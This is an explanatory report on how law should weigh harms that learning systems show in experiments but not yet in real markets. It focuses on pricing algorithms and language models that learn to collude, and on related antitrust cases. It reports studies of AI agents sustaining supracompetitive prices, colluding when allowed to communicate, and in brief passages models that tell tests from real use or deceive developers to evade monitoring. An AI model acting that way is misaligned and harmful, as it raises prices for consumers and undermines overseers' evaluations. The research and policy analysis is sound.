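# Regulating harms that learning systems show in tests but not yet in use

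## Harms seen in tests but not in use: what the law has to decide

Software that learns from training sometimes does harmful things in experiments that nobody has observed it doing in ordinary use. Courts and regulators have to decide how much weight to give those experiments. Pricing software is the best-studied case. Suppose two shops each let a program set their prices, with profit as its only goal. The programs learn separately, never communicate, and have no instruction to cooperate. In a simulated market, they try different prices and settle on supracompetitive ones, meaning prices above the level that independent competition would produce. If one program undercuts the other, both charge low prices for a while and then raise them again. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated such markets a thousand at a time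 and consistently got this result. No court has found separately trained programs doing the same in a real market.

Two managers who fixed those prices over the phone would have formed a cartel. The programs made no such agreement, and Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcement typically targets explicit agreements between competitors. Existing law may therefore be unable to address the behaviour, but it may not need to if the behaviour is only an artefact of the simulation.

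### Laboratory and field

A *learning system* is software whose behaviour comes from training or trial and error, without its designers specifying each action in advance. The pricing programs and the language models behind chatbots are both learning systems. A *laboratory demonstration* is a behaviour produced in a simulation, experiment or evaluation that researchers or the developer set up. *Elicited behaviour* is behaviour that appeared in a test designed to bring it out, for instance when a tester builds a situation in which a model gains by deceiving its developer. It can be hard to tell whether a test observed a behaviour or elicited it. Calvano and colleagues never told their programs to collude, but let them explore widely and interact until their behaviour stabilised, which took longer than most shops would wait.

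*Deployment* is the use of a system on real tasks with real customers, markets or infrastructure, and *field evidence* is data from deployment that shows a behaviour or its effects. Statutes can define deployment differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers of the largest AI models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but not when the main purpose is to evaluate the model. A company that uses an unreleased model on its own code has therefore not deployed it under the statute, although the work is real. Harm can also occur before deployment, as in 2026, when AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations.

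Field evidence also varies in how much it shows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on pricing by language models, describes the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises real prices as substantial. De Cooman (2025), in *A tale of obsession*, wrote that after ten years of research no one had noticed autonomous collusion in any actual market. Both statements can be true, because a rise in prices after petrol stations adopt pricing software is evidence of an effect but does not show whether the programs learned to collude or reached high prices some other way. The economist Joseph Harrington reads the best-known study, of German petrol stations, as showing that a third party's algorithm raised prices. The American lawsuits that Harrington (2026) surveys in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* likewise concern competitors who take price recommendations from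 the same company, which is a different problem from two programs that learn separately.

There is little field research on algorithmic collusion. Nazzini and Henderson called the amount of empirical work "woefully little" in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (2024). In *AI and collusion* (2026), Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found only "a few" real-world studies alongside the theory and simulations, and saw no overall consensus.

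### Why the field record may be empty

The simplest explanation is that the behaviour does not happen outside the laboratory. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note written for the G7 governments, collects the reasons competition authorities give for thinking so. Programs need time to learn, and a company might have to accept long losses meanwhile. Real markets keep changing. Companies and their algorithms differ, which makes coordination harder. The simulations give some support to the point about learning time. The programs of Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take several years at a few minutes a round. But their prices began to rise much earlier, and a company can do part of the training offline before its program sets real prices. The OECD also reports comments from stakeholders in Japan who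 thought parallel behaviour by pricing algorithms "somewhat unrealistic". They may be right, though businesses that use such algorithms have an interest in that conclusion.

The behaviour may instead be happening undetected. Ezrachi and Stucke argue for this possibility in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, against economists who think it unlikely. Human cartels leave evidence such as emails, meetings and sometimes a member's confession, but programs that learn to keep prices high leave none of these. Companies seldom disclose what pricing software they run, and high prices have many innocent explanations, such as high costs, strong demand or even a program that has failed to learn its job. To tell collusion from these, an investigator has to know how each program would respond to a price cut, which market prices alone rarely reveal.

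The systems able to collude may also not be in use yet. According to the OECD, the Italian competition authority reported in 2024 that airlines flying between the mainland and Sicily and Sardinia made little use of artificial intelligence in pricing and relied mostly on rules and human control. Finding no learned collusion on those routes in 2024 would have shown only that airlines had not bought learning systems.

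Finally, a harm seen in tests may not appear in use because safeguards are preventing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no such weapon appears, the safeguards may have worked, or the models may never have been capable of helping, and the absence of a weapon would not show which. The same ambiguity would arise in pricing if companies followed the CMA's suggestion to write explicit anti-collusion constraints into pricing tools built on language models.

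These explanations point to different policies. A behaviour that will only ever occur in tests needs no rule. If it already occurs in use but goes unnoticed, better detection is needed. If it will appear only in more capable systems, governments need to prepare before those systems arrive. If safeguards are preventing it, a government would be making a serious mistake if it removed them because no harm had been recorded.

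### How much "no case found" proves

How much weight to give a record with no cases depends on how likely investigators were to find a case if one existed. If the prior probability that the behaviour occurs is 30%, a figure chosen for illustration, then it occurs in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what is known so far.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a harm seen in tests is also occurring in use, so that it occurs in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds. If regulators detect such a harm 90% of the time, they miss it in 30 of those 300 worlds. They also find nothing in the 700 worlds where it isn't occurring. If they report nothing, the chance that the harm is occurring therefore falls to about 4% (30 out of 730). If they detect it only 10% of the time, they miss it in 270 worlds, and the chance falls only to about 28% (270 out of 970).

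If the prior probability is *p* and the detection probability is *d*, the probability after an unsuccessful search is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), assuming regulators never report a case where none exists.

| Chance of detecting the behaviour if it occurs | Worlds in which regulators miss it | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 4% |
| 50% | 150 | 18% |
| 10% | 270 | 28% |
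| 0% | 300 | 30% |

The bottom row describes systems that nobody has deployed. No harm could have been detected in use, so the probability that they would cause harm once deployed is still the one estimated from laboratory evidence.

Nobody has measured *d* for collusion between separately trained programs. It was probably low for most of the decade that De Cooman reviews, because most outsiders had no access to the software and few authorities were searching systematically. His observation that nobody has noticed a case is therefore weaker evidence of absence than ten years of research might suggest. The CMA now actively screens markets for algorithmic collusion and has hired people who can analyse how pricing systems work. If it still finds nothing in a few years, that will be stronger evidence of absence than the lack of known cases was in 2020.

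### Acting after harm and acting before it

Some rules apply after harm has occurred, as when a competition authority fines a cartel or a customer sues for the overcharge. Others apply before it, by banning a practice, requiring a test before release or attaching conditions to use. Either kind can restrict something harmless (a *false positive*) or fail to restrict something harmful (a *false negative*).

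Rules that apply after harm occurs depend on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to its cause. Where detection is poor, they tend to produce false negatives, and the table gives a rough idea of how many. Rules that apply beforehand tend to produce false positives, because they also bind companies whose systems would never have caused harm. For example, pricing programs implicitly pass information to one another by reacting to each other's prices, and a regulator worried about collusion might want to ban this. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), a theoretical paper, implies that in some markets programs need this information to find the *competitive* price, so a blanket ban would also hurt consumers there. The proof uses a worst-case market that may not be typical. The result still counts against a blanket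 ban, but not against a narrower rule.

Either kind of rule can err in both directions. A court can mistake innocent parallel pricing for a conspiracy, and a test before release can pass a dangerous system. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

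Restricting a system makes sense when the probability of harm times the loss from a false negative (leaving a harmful system alone) exceeds the probability of no harm times the loss from a false positive (restricting a harmless one). In the detection example, a good search that finds nothing leaves 30 worlds with harm and 700 without, so a false negative would have to be about 23 times as bad as a false positive to justify restriction. A poor search that finds nothing leaves 270 worlds with harm and 700 without, so about 2.6 times as bad is enough. A less burdensome measure, such as a duty to keep records, is far easier to justify than a ban after either search.

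Calvano and colleagues argue that learning systems shift the balance between false negatives and false positives. Competition authorities have tolerated *tacit collusion*, in which rivals keep prices high just by watching and responding to each other, partly because they thought people could rarely do it. If programs can do it easily, tolerating it will produce more false negatives. But an authority can demand a program and test it in a simulation of the market, which it could never do with a sales manager. That should reduce false positives, though how much depends on how closely the simulation matches the real market.

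### Four legal uses of a laboratory result

A regulator can cite a laboratory result as **proof of a risk** to justify a rule for a whole class of systems. The argument is then about whether the result carries over to the field. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two reasons why it may not: models can produce inflated test results, and test conditions can differ from real ones. De Cooman objects that the evidence on pricing cannot establish autonomous collusion "with an absolute certainty". That is a fair reason to do more research, but it asks too much as a reason to hold off regulating, since a rule about risk needs evidence of a probability.

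A test result can also serve as **notice to the developer**, meaning evidence that a particular company knew, or should have known, what its system might do. The OECD has recommended asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's collusive behaviour. The strength of the evidence depends largely on who ran the test. An internal test of the software a hotel chain uses is hard to explain away, but a journal article about simple programs in a simulated market gives the chain only a vague warning about that software. A company may prefer not to test if the results could later make it liable, unless the law also holds it responsible for what a reasonable test would have shown.

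A claimant might offer the result as **evidence of a defect**, meaning that the product as built behaves unacceptably. This requires a test of the product itself under conditions that could arise in ordinary use. One obstacle is access. When the Italian authority investigated how Amazon's marketplace chose its featured offers, it could not see inside the algorithm and had to observe its responses to "laboratory" inputs. According to the OECD note, this method may miss both the algorithm's overall functioning and its future behaviour. With pricing programs, another obstacle is that collusion can depend on which programs are paired. Calvano and colleagues took programs that had learned to collude and gave them new partners. The extra profit from collusion, measured on a scale from 0% at competitive prices to 100% at monopoly prices, fell from 85% to about 20% immediately after the switch, then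 recovered quickly as the programs adapted. A court that examined only one shop's program might therefore not find the defect.

Lastly, the law can treat a test result as **a fact that must be reported**, whether or not anyone is at fault. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most of the listed incidents require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such deception if it occurs during routine internal work, but not if it appears in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". An elicited result can still become public, because developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their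 catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model.

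## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude: experiments and market data

Companies can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects a price cut to cost more than it brings in. Suppose two firms sell the same product and each earns 50 per period at a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival takes every customer and earns 100, but the rival then drops its price for good and neither firm earns anything again. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the firm's *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit next period. If δ is 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 50 + 45 + 40.5 and so on, which adds up to 50 / (1 − δ) = 500, compared with 100 for undercutting. The two are equal when δ is 0.5, so colluding is at least as profitable as undercutting whenever δ is 0.5 or higher.

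*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for two sellers, δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*). *D* is the one-off profit from undercutting, *C* the profit per period from colluding and *N* the profit per period once collusion has collapsed. With the numbers above, the threshold is (100 − 50) / (100 − 0), or one half. If the rival notices a price cut only half the time, the threshold rises to two thirds. It also rises to two thirds if three firms share the 100, because each then has less to lose. This is why economists expect collusion to be harder where prices are hidden or there are many sellers.

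The arithmetic shows that firms can sustain a high price, but they may never reach one. Competing forever is also stable, since neither firm gains by raising its price alone. Managers could move from competition to a high price by talking to each other. Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether programs could do so by trial and error.

### Learning a price from a table of scores

Their programs use Q-learning, a method from 1989 in which a program keeps a table of scores. Each row is a situation, meaning the pair of prices the two firms charged last period, and each column is a price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 scores. Each score estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards.

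After each period the program revises one score, for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) · *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α · [π + δ · max *Q*(*s′*, *p′*)]

In this rule, *s* is the old situation, *p* the price charged, π the profit that followed and *s′* the new situation. The last term is the best score available in the new situation. The learning rate, α, sets how far one period's experience moves the score. Suppose the old score is 6.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best score in the new situation is 6.20. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new score is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.89), or about 6.03.

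The last term makes collusion possible. A price cut brings a good profit at once, but if the rival usually responds with a low price, the cut leads to situations with poor scores. Over many repetitions this lowers the score for cutting, without anyone programming in the rule that undercutting starts a price war.

These programs sometimes pick a price at random, because a program that always charged the best-scoring price would never test the others. All choices are random at first, and the share falls over time. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods, and under 2% after a million. A session ends when each program's best-scoring price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row.

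The market is a standard one in economics. Customers split between the two firms and buying nothing, according to the prices:

share of firm 1 = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

Each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's current price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. For every 100 potential customers, each firm earns about 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price.

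Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the *profit gain*, which is actual profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. With competitive profit at 22.3 and monopoly profit at 33.75, a firm that earns 32 has a profit gain of about 85%. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average profit gain for each was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% for the combination they examined most closely.

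### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues checked in several ways that the high prices did not come from programs that had learned badly. In about half the sessions, each program's pricing was the best possible response to the other's. On average, the programs gave up only 0.2% of the profit they could have made. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not respond to a price cut, also made only modest gains. Some of the remaining gain came from rounding, because the programs could choose only from a fixed list of prices. Rounding the competitive price up to the next listed price would by itself produce a gain of about 12%.

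In the most informative test, the researchers waited until a pair of programs had settled on prices, made one undercut the other for a single period, and then let both carry on as they had learned. The other program cut its own price in the next period, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had undercut earned less profit than if it had kept its price.

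The programs learned to punish a price cut briefly and then raise prices again, whereas the firms in the opening example cut prices permanently. Each program tried random prices while learning, so permanent punishment would have trapped both at low prices after the first accidental cut.

Not everyone accepts that these price drops are punishment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, cite work by Epivent and Lambin, who found that such programs also cut their prices after a rival *raises* its price, even when they have learned to charge less than the competitive level. The cuts may therefore be a general reaction to anything unfamiliar. Calvano and colleagues do have evidence that the cuts are punishment. After a small forced cut, both programs then charged even less than the cut price, which would be odd if they were merely drifting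 back to their earlier prices. Settings with harsher price drops also had higher profit gains. But before calling the response retaliation, a lawyer should test how the same programs respond to a price rise.

The collusion weakened but didn't disappear in markets where colluding is harder. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random, and in that market undercutting was often profitable. Calvano and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time, so they didn't test a market that combined four firms, unpredictable demand and frequent new entrants.

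### Language models as price setters

A large language model comes already trained, so it avoids the long and costly learning that Q-learning needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put such models in the same kind of market. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each period, a model received its firm's unit cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was also a computer.

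Fish and colleagues told every model to maximise long-run profit, then ended the instructions in one of two ways. In one version, they repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that a firm usually sells more when it prices below a competitor. They did not mention cooperation or price wars in either ending. They ran each version 21 times and measured prices over the last 50 periods.

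Both versions of the instructions produced prices above the competitive level. With the ending about undercutting, the average price was 1.69, and the average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 55%. With the ending about profitability, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. A company might not notice the difference between these instructions or expect it to affect customers.

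To find out why one set of instructions led to higher prices, Fish and colleagues read the models' notes. Models given those instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars. But written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's choices. To test the link, the researchers returned to early points in finished runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model set the price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The notes therefore affect prices, but an effect of this size explains only part of the gap between these prices and competitive ones.

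Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly than Calvano and colleagues do, counting any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to. They found that language models tended to follow a rival's price up and down, which fits a scheme of reward and punishment, but they did not repeat the forced price cut. Their evidence that the models charge too much is therefore stronger than their evidence about how the models keep prices high.

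In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and the profit gain was about 43%. That is lower than GPT-4's near-monopoly profits, but GPT-5.2 still did not compete prices down. The models in these experiments could not message each other. The researchers point to a 2026 simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models could communicate and used this to collude.

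### Mixed markets

Most of these experiments pair identical programs. In a real market, one firm may want quick profits, another may have poor data on its rivals, and a third may use different software. Keppo and colleagues varied such conditions one at a time, mainly with an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. They instructed "patient" models to value future profit at a discount factor of 0.95 and "impatient" ones to maximise only immediate profit. They repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

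| Two sellers in the market | Price above competitive level, DeepSeek | Same, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% | 36% |
| Only one can see its rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 21% | not tested |
| Language model and trained Q-learning program | 2% | not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% | not tested |

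Differences between sellers lowered prices in most cases, but differences in model size did not. The larger model settled on a steady high price early and the smaller one gradually followed, though their prices took more than twice as long to converge as those of two equal models. A regulator therefore can't assume that every kind of difference between sellers protects customers.

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile, which seems fair for the DeepSeek model, but the GPT-5-mini results are less reassuring. Its mixed pairs charged 36% and 42% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two identical DeepSeek models. Two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged about 2.31, far above even the monopoly price of 1.92. At that price so many customers stay away that the profit gain is only about 14%, so a regulator who looked only at profits could miss how much more customers were paying.

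DeepSeek prices also fell as the number of sellers rose from three to five, but they stayed above the competitive level. They were 36% above the two-seller competitive price with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and the five never settled on a common price. In this market model, the competitive price itself falls as sellers are added, to about 1.31 with five, so the five-seller price of 1.51 was about 15% too high.

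Keppo and colleagues also tried instructing GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion. Prices fell to about 1.04, barely above cost. The instruction changed the model's behaviour but also made it worse at setting prices, since either firm could have earned more by charging more. The researchers add that companies may have little reason to include such an instruction, and that outsiders may be unable to check whether they have.

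### Timing and what the programs can see

The standard experiments also have both sellers change their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud and colleagues instead had each Q-learning program change its price at random times, with a setting from 0 to 1 controlling how often the two changed together. They tested programs that were given no information about the rival's price, programs that were given the rival's average price since their own last change, and programs that were given its current price.

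Changing prices at different times reduced collusion, but how much depended on what the programs knew about their rival. Programs that had no information about their rival, or saw only an average, charged high prices only when the two usually changed prices at the same time. Programs that saw the rival's current price kept colluding even when the two rarely changed prices at the same time. Online shops can usually look up a rival's current price automatically, so the finding is less reassuring for online retail than for markets where sellers negotiate prices privately.

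The simulations found that collusion was easier when prices changed at the same time, which also bears on rules meant to help customers compare prices. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies link the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also made petrol prices public, but without requiring stations to change them together, and research there found a benefit to competition.

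Pricing programs that use no data about rivals can also produce high prices. Suppose two shops happen to raise their prices together. Each loses few customers, because the other shop has become more expensive too. A program that uses only its own shop's prices and sales will estimate that customers don't mind paying more, and will raise the price again. Earlier studies suggested that a company might profit from using such a program and could plausibly deny any wrongdoing.

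Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, found that sellers don't reliably profit from ignoring their rivals' prices. The sellers they study estimate demand from noisy sales data and charge the price that looks best, with small random changes to keep learning. If all of them ignore their rivals and experiment too little, prices can end up almost anywhere between the competitive and the collusive level, depending on chance. But a seller that experiments more than the others does better, which pushes everyone to experiment more, and prices then move to the competitive level. A seller that tracks its rivals' prices earns more than one that doesn't. The only stable outcome is for all sellers to track their rivals' prices, and prices are then competitive.

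Wu and Zeevi's model makes accidental high prices less of a worry in the long run, though customers may still overpay until sellers discover that their software is poor. The model has little bearing on the collusion that Calvano and colleagues found, because its sellers consider only the next period when they set prices, so fear of later consequences does not stop them from undercutting each other.

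### Did somebody have to tune the programs together?

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) object that the experiments leave out the people who set the programs up. In most experiments, one researcher chooses the settings for both firms. Real competitors would each choose the settings that earned them the most, given the other's choice. If programs set up that way price competitively, high prices require the designers to coordinate, and the collusion is an ordinary conspiracy between people.

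To test this, they simulated the choice of settings as a game. Two designers each picked a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning program, with ten options for each setting, giving 1,000 possible programs per designer and a million pairs. Every pair competed for 40,000 rounds, and each designer was scored on average profit over all of them, including losses made while learning. Only one pair was stable, meaning neither designer could do better by changing settings alone. Its prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. In the pairs with the highest combined profit, the two programs had different settings, so on this account the danger comes from designers tuning their programs jointly, whether or not they choose the same settings.

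Calvano and colleagues can partly answer this, because their results held across all 10,000 combinations of settings they tried, without anyone having to search for a special one. But both programs had the same settings in every combination, and the profit gain counted only earnings after learning had finished. Carissimo and colleagues are right that a company that pays for its program's mistakes might choose differently.

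Language models weaken the objection further. A company that uses one doesn't choose a learning rate or need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Keppo and colleagues found that patient DeepSeek pairs settled on high prices after about 195 periods, or roughly eight days if prices change every hour. Two competitors can also end up with near-identical software just by picking the same popular model. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level even when the two firms used different instructions, but the firm whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival. Companies that compare results might therefore gradually adopt the more competitive instructions, as Carissimo and colleagues would predict.

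The legal conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. A designer has to know or guess a rival's settings to choose the best response to them, and many companies will accept the defaults. Two firms that keep the same defaults have neither tuned their programs competitively nor conspired. "Orchestration" fits a single supplier that sets up the programs of competing firms, which is closer to the facts in the lawsuits over shared pricing software.

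The disagreement also affects what an investigator should measure. In the opening example, a colluding firm earns 50 when its rival charges the high price, but it could earn 100 by undercutting. The difference of 50 is its *regret*, the extra profit that a better rule would have earned against the same rival prices. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) connects this measure to proposals for auditing pricing software.

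### Petrol stations and online sellers

The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu published the best-known field study in 2024. They used price records from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred which ones had from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to its neighbours. Because stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't, they relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which a single station does not control.

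In the 2020 working paper, adoption raised profit margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not rise when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins were 28% higher than in areas where neither had. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

This pattern is hard to explain as better pricing by individual stations. Software that only forecasts demand well should also help a station that has no competitors or one that adopts alone. The year's delay would be expected if the programs need time to learn. Keppo and colleagues think the result fits their finding that collusion weakens when different kinds of software compete.

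The study is much weaker evidence of self-taught collusion, because the researchers never saw the software. They could not tell whether two neighbouring stations had separate programs or bought the same one from the same supplier, which might have designed it with both customers in mind. They also could not force a price cut and watch how the other program responded. The delay might reflect managers gradually learning to use a new tool.

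Leon Musolff studied detailed data on Amazon marketplace sellers who use automatic repricing tools. Many of these tools undercut the cheapest rival by a small amount, which drives prices down step by step. Some sellers added a rule that regularly resets their price to a high level, hoping that rivals' tools would raise their prices too before the undercutting began again. Musolff found that rivals often did follow, so the resets kept prices higher than undercutting alone would have. The size of the effect on customers depends on how long each high-price phase lasts.

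The sellers' intentions are clearer here than in Germany, and they are evidence against self-taught collusion. People chose the reset rule because they expected competitors to respond to it, and the programs followed that fixed rule without learning.

Company accounts provide less direct evidence. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. That could reflect collusion, but a firm can also raise its markup on its own by working out which customers will pay more.

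As of early December 2026, no court, competition authority or published field study is known to have established that independently trained programs learned on their own to collude in a real market. The "few" real-world studies that the CMA mentioned in March are the German and Amazon ones. Wu and Zeevi cited the same two in October and called the empirical evidence sparse. There is hardly any field data on language models. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues judged such uses too recent to have produced much public data.

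## The agreement requirement and the pricing cases from 2015 to 2026

Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, has banned every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Judges read those words as requiring an agreement between at least two parties. Shops that each decide independently to charge high prices do not violate Section 1, however much their customers overpay. Even if an economist proved that two pricing programs had learned to keep prices high in a real market, a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement.

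People can agree without writing or saying anything. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software. Plaintiffs may prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence alone, because conspirators rarely leave records that their customers can find.

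The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. Courts usually decide this under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. But a price-fixing agreement between competitors is illegal *per se*, so the plaintiff has to prove the agreement but not its effect on the market. Plaintiffs in the pricing-software cases therefore have a strong reason to look for an agreement among the competitors, not just one between each competitor and the software company.

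### Parallel prices and "plus factors"

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers sued regional phone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons for staying away. Since then, a plaintiff who can point only to parallel conduct loses before *discovery*, the stage at which the parties must hand over documents and data. To reach discovery, a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable. This rule is hard on customers who suspect a pricing program, because the defendants hold the code and data that would confirm their suspicion.

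Courts call the additional facts *plus factors*. The Third Circuit lists three main kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a company in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors assuring each other of what they will do. In a market with few sellers, motive and seemingly irrational conduct prove little, because both are also present in tacit collusion, which Section 1 does not prohibit.

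Two shops whose programs learned separately to charge high prices would probably win at this stage. Their prices move together, and both shops want more profit. Each program passes up the quick gain from undercutting, but only because it has learned that the other will respond. Nobody gave anyone an assurance. A plaintiff could try to add a test like that of Calvano and colleagues, who forced one program to cut its price and watched the other retaliate. The test would show very clearly that the programs keep prices high by responding to each other, but courts have already said that sellers responding to each other is not enough.

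Competitors can also agree through another company, such as a supplier or adviser. In a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*, that company is the hub and its dealings with each competitor are the spokes. To prove price-fixing, the plaintiff must also show the *rim*, an agreement connecting the competitors. In the 1990s, for example, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker agreed on the condition that its rivals did too, and those conditions formed the rim.

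### A discount cap in Lithuania

European Union law prohibits agreements between competitors and also *concerted practices*, in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to shared software in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a common online booking system. In August 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

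The court ruled that judges could presume an agency had joined a concerted practice if it knew about the message and did nothing. An agency could rebut the presumption by objecting openly, reporting the matter to the authorities or showing that it had regularly given discounts above the cap. But the authority could not assume an agency had read the message just because the administrator had sent it. Other evidence had to support that conclusion, and the agency had to be able to challenge it.

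American plaintiffs have to show a commitment to a common scheme, whereas in *Eturas* knowledge and silence could be enough. The European test would therefore make it easier to hold companies liable for using a common pricing tool that they know limits competition. It would not clearly help with separately trained programs, because two shops whose programs learn from market prices may never receive a warning like the written message that staff at the Lithuanian agencies could read.

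### Poster sellers who agreed first

In April 2015 the US Justice Department announced its first criminal prosecution of a price-fixing conspiracy aimed at online commerce. David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, had agreed with other sellers to fix the prices of certain posters. He then programmed his company's pricing software to set prices according to the agreement. He pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

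Britain's CMA decided a closely related case in August 2016. Two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site unless another seller was cheaper. Both used repricing software to carry out the agreement, and their staff stayed in touch to deal with problems. The CMA fined Trod £163,371. GB eye paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

The software made these cartels easier to run, since it could track and change far more prices than a person could. The authorities had evidence that people had agreed on prices and then set the software accordingly, so they did not have to work out what the programs had learned, if anything. If one seller had instead set its software never to undercut a particular rival, and the rival had independently set its own to match that seller's price, customers would have paid the same prices, but there would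 have been no agreement to prosecute.

### Two groups of hotels and one software company

More recent lawsuits concern competitors that use the same pricing software and whose managers may never have discussed prices. In two of them, hotel guests sued over Cendyn's software, which recommends room prices at least once a day. One suit was about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and the other about casino-hotels in Atlantic City.

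In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, guests of Las Vegas hotels alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. They also alleged that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. A district court dismissed both claims, and the guests abandoned the first on appeal. Judge Carlos Bea (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, therefore had to decide only whether the licences themselves restrained competition.

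Bea held that the hotels' licences for Cendyn's software did not restrain trade in hotel rooms. Cendyn sold software to hotels and had no role in supplying rooms, much as a tax adviser can affect a hotel's profits without being part of the hotel trade. The licences did not require any hotel to charge a recommended price or stop it from using other software. Bea also compared Cendyn to a firm that researches what hotel guests want. Several hotels might hire the same firm and make similar changes, but each would still want to take customers from the others.

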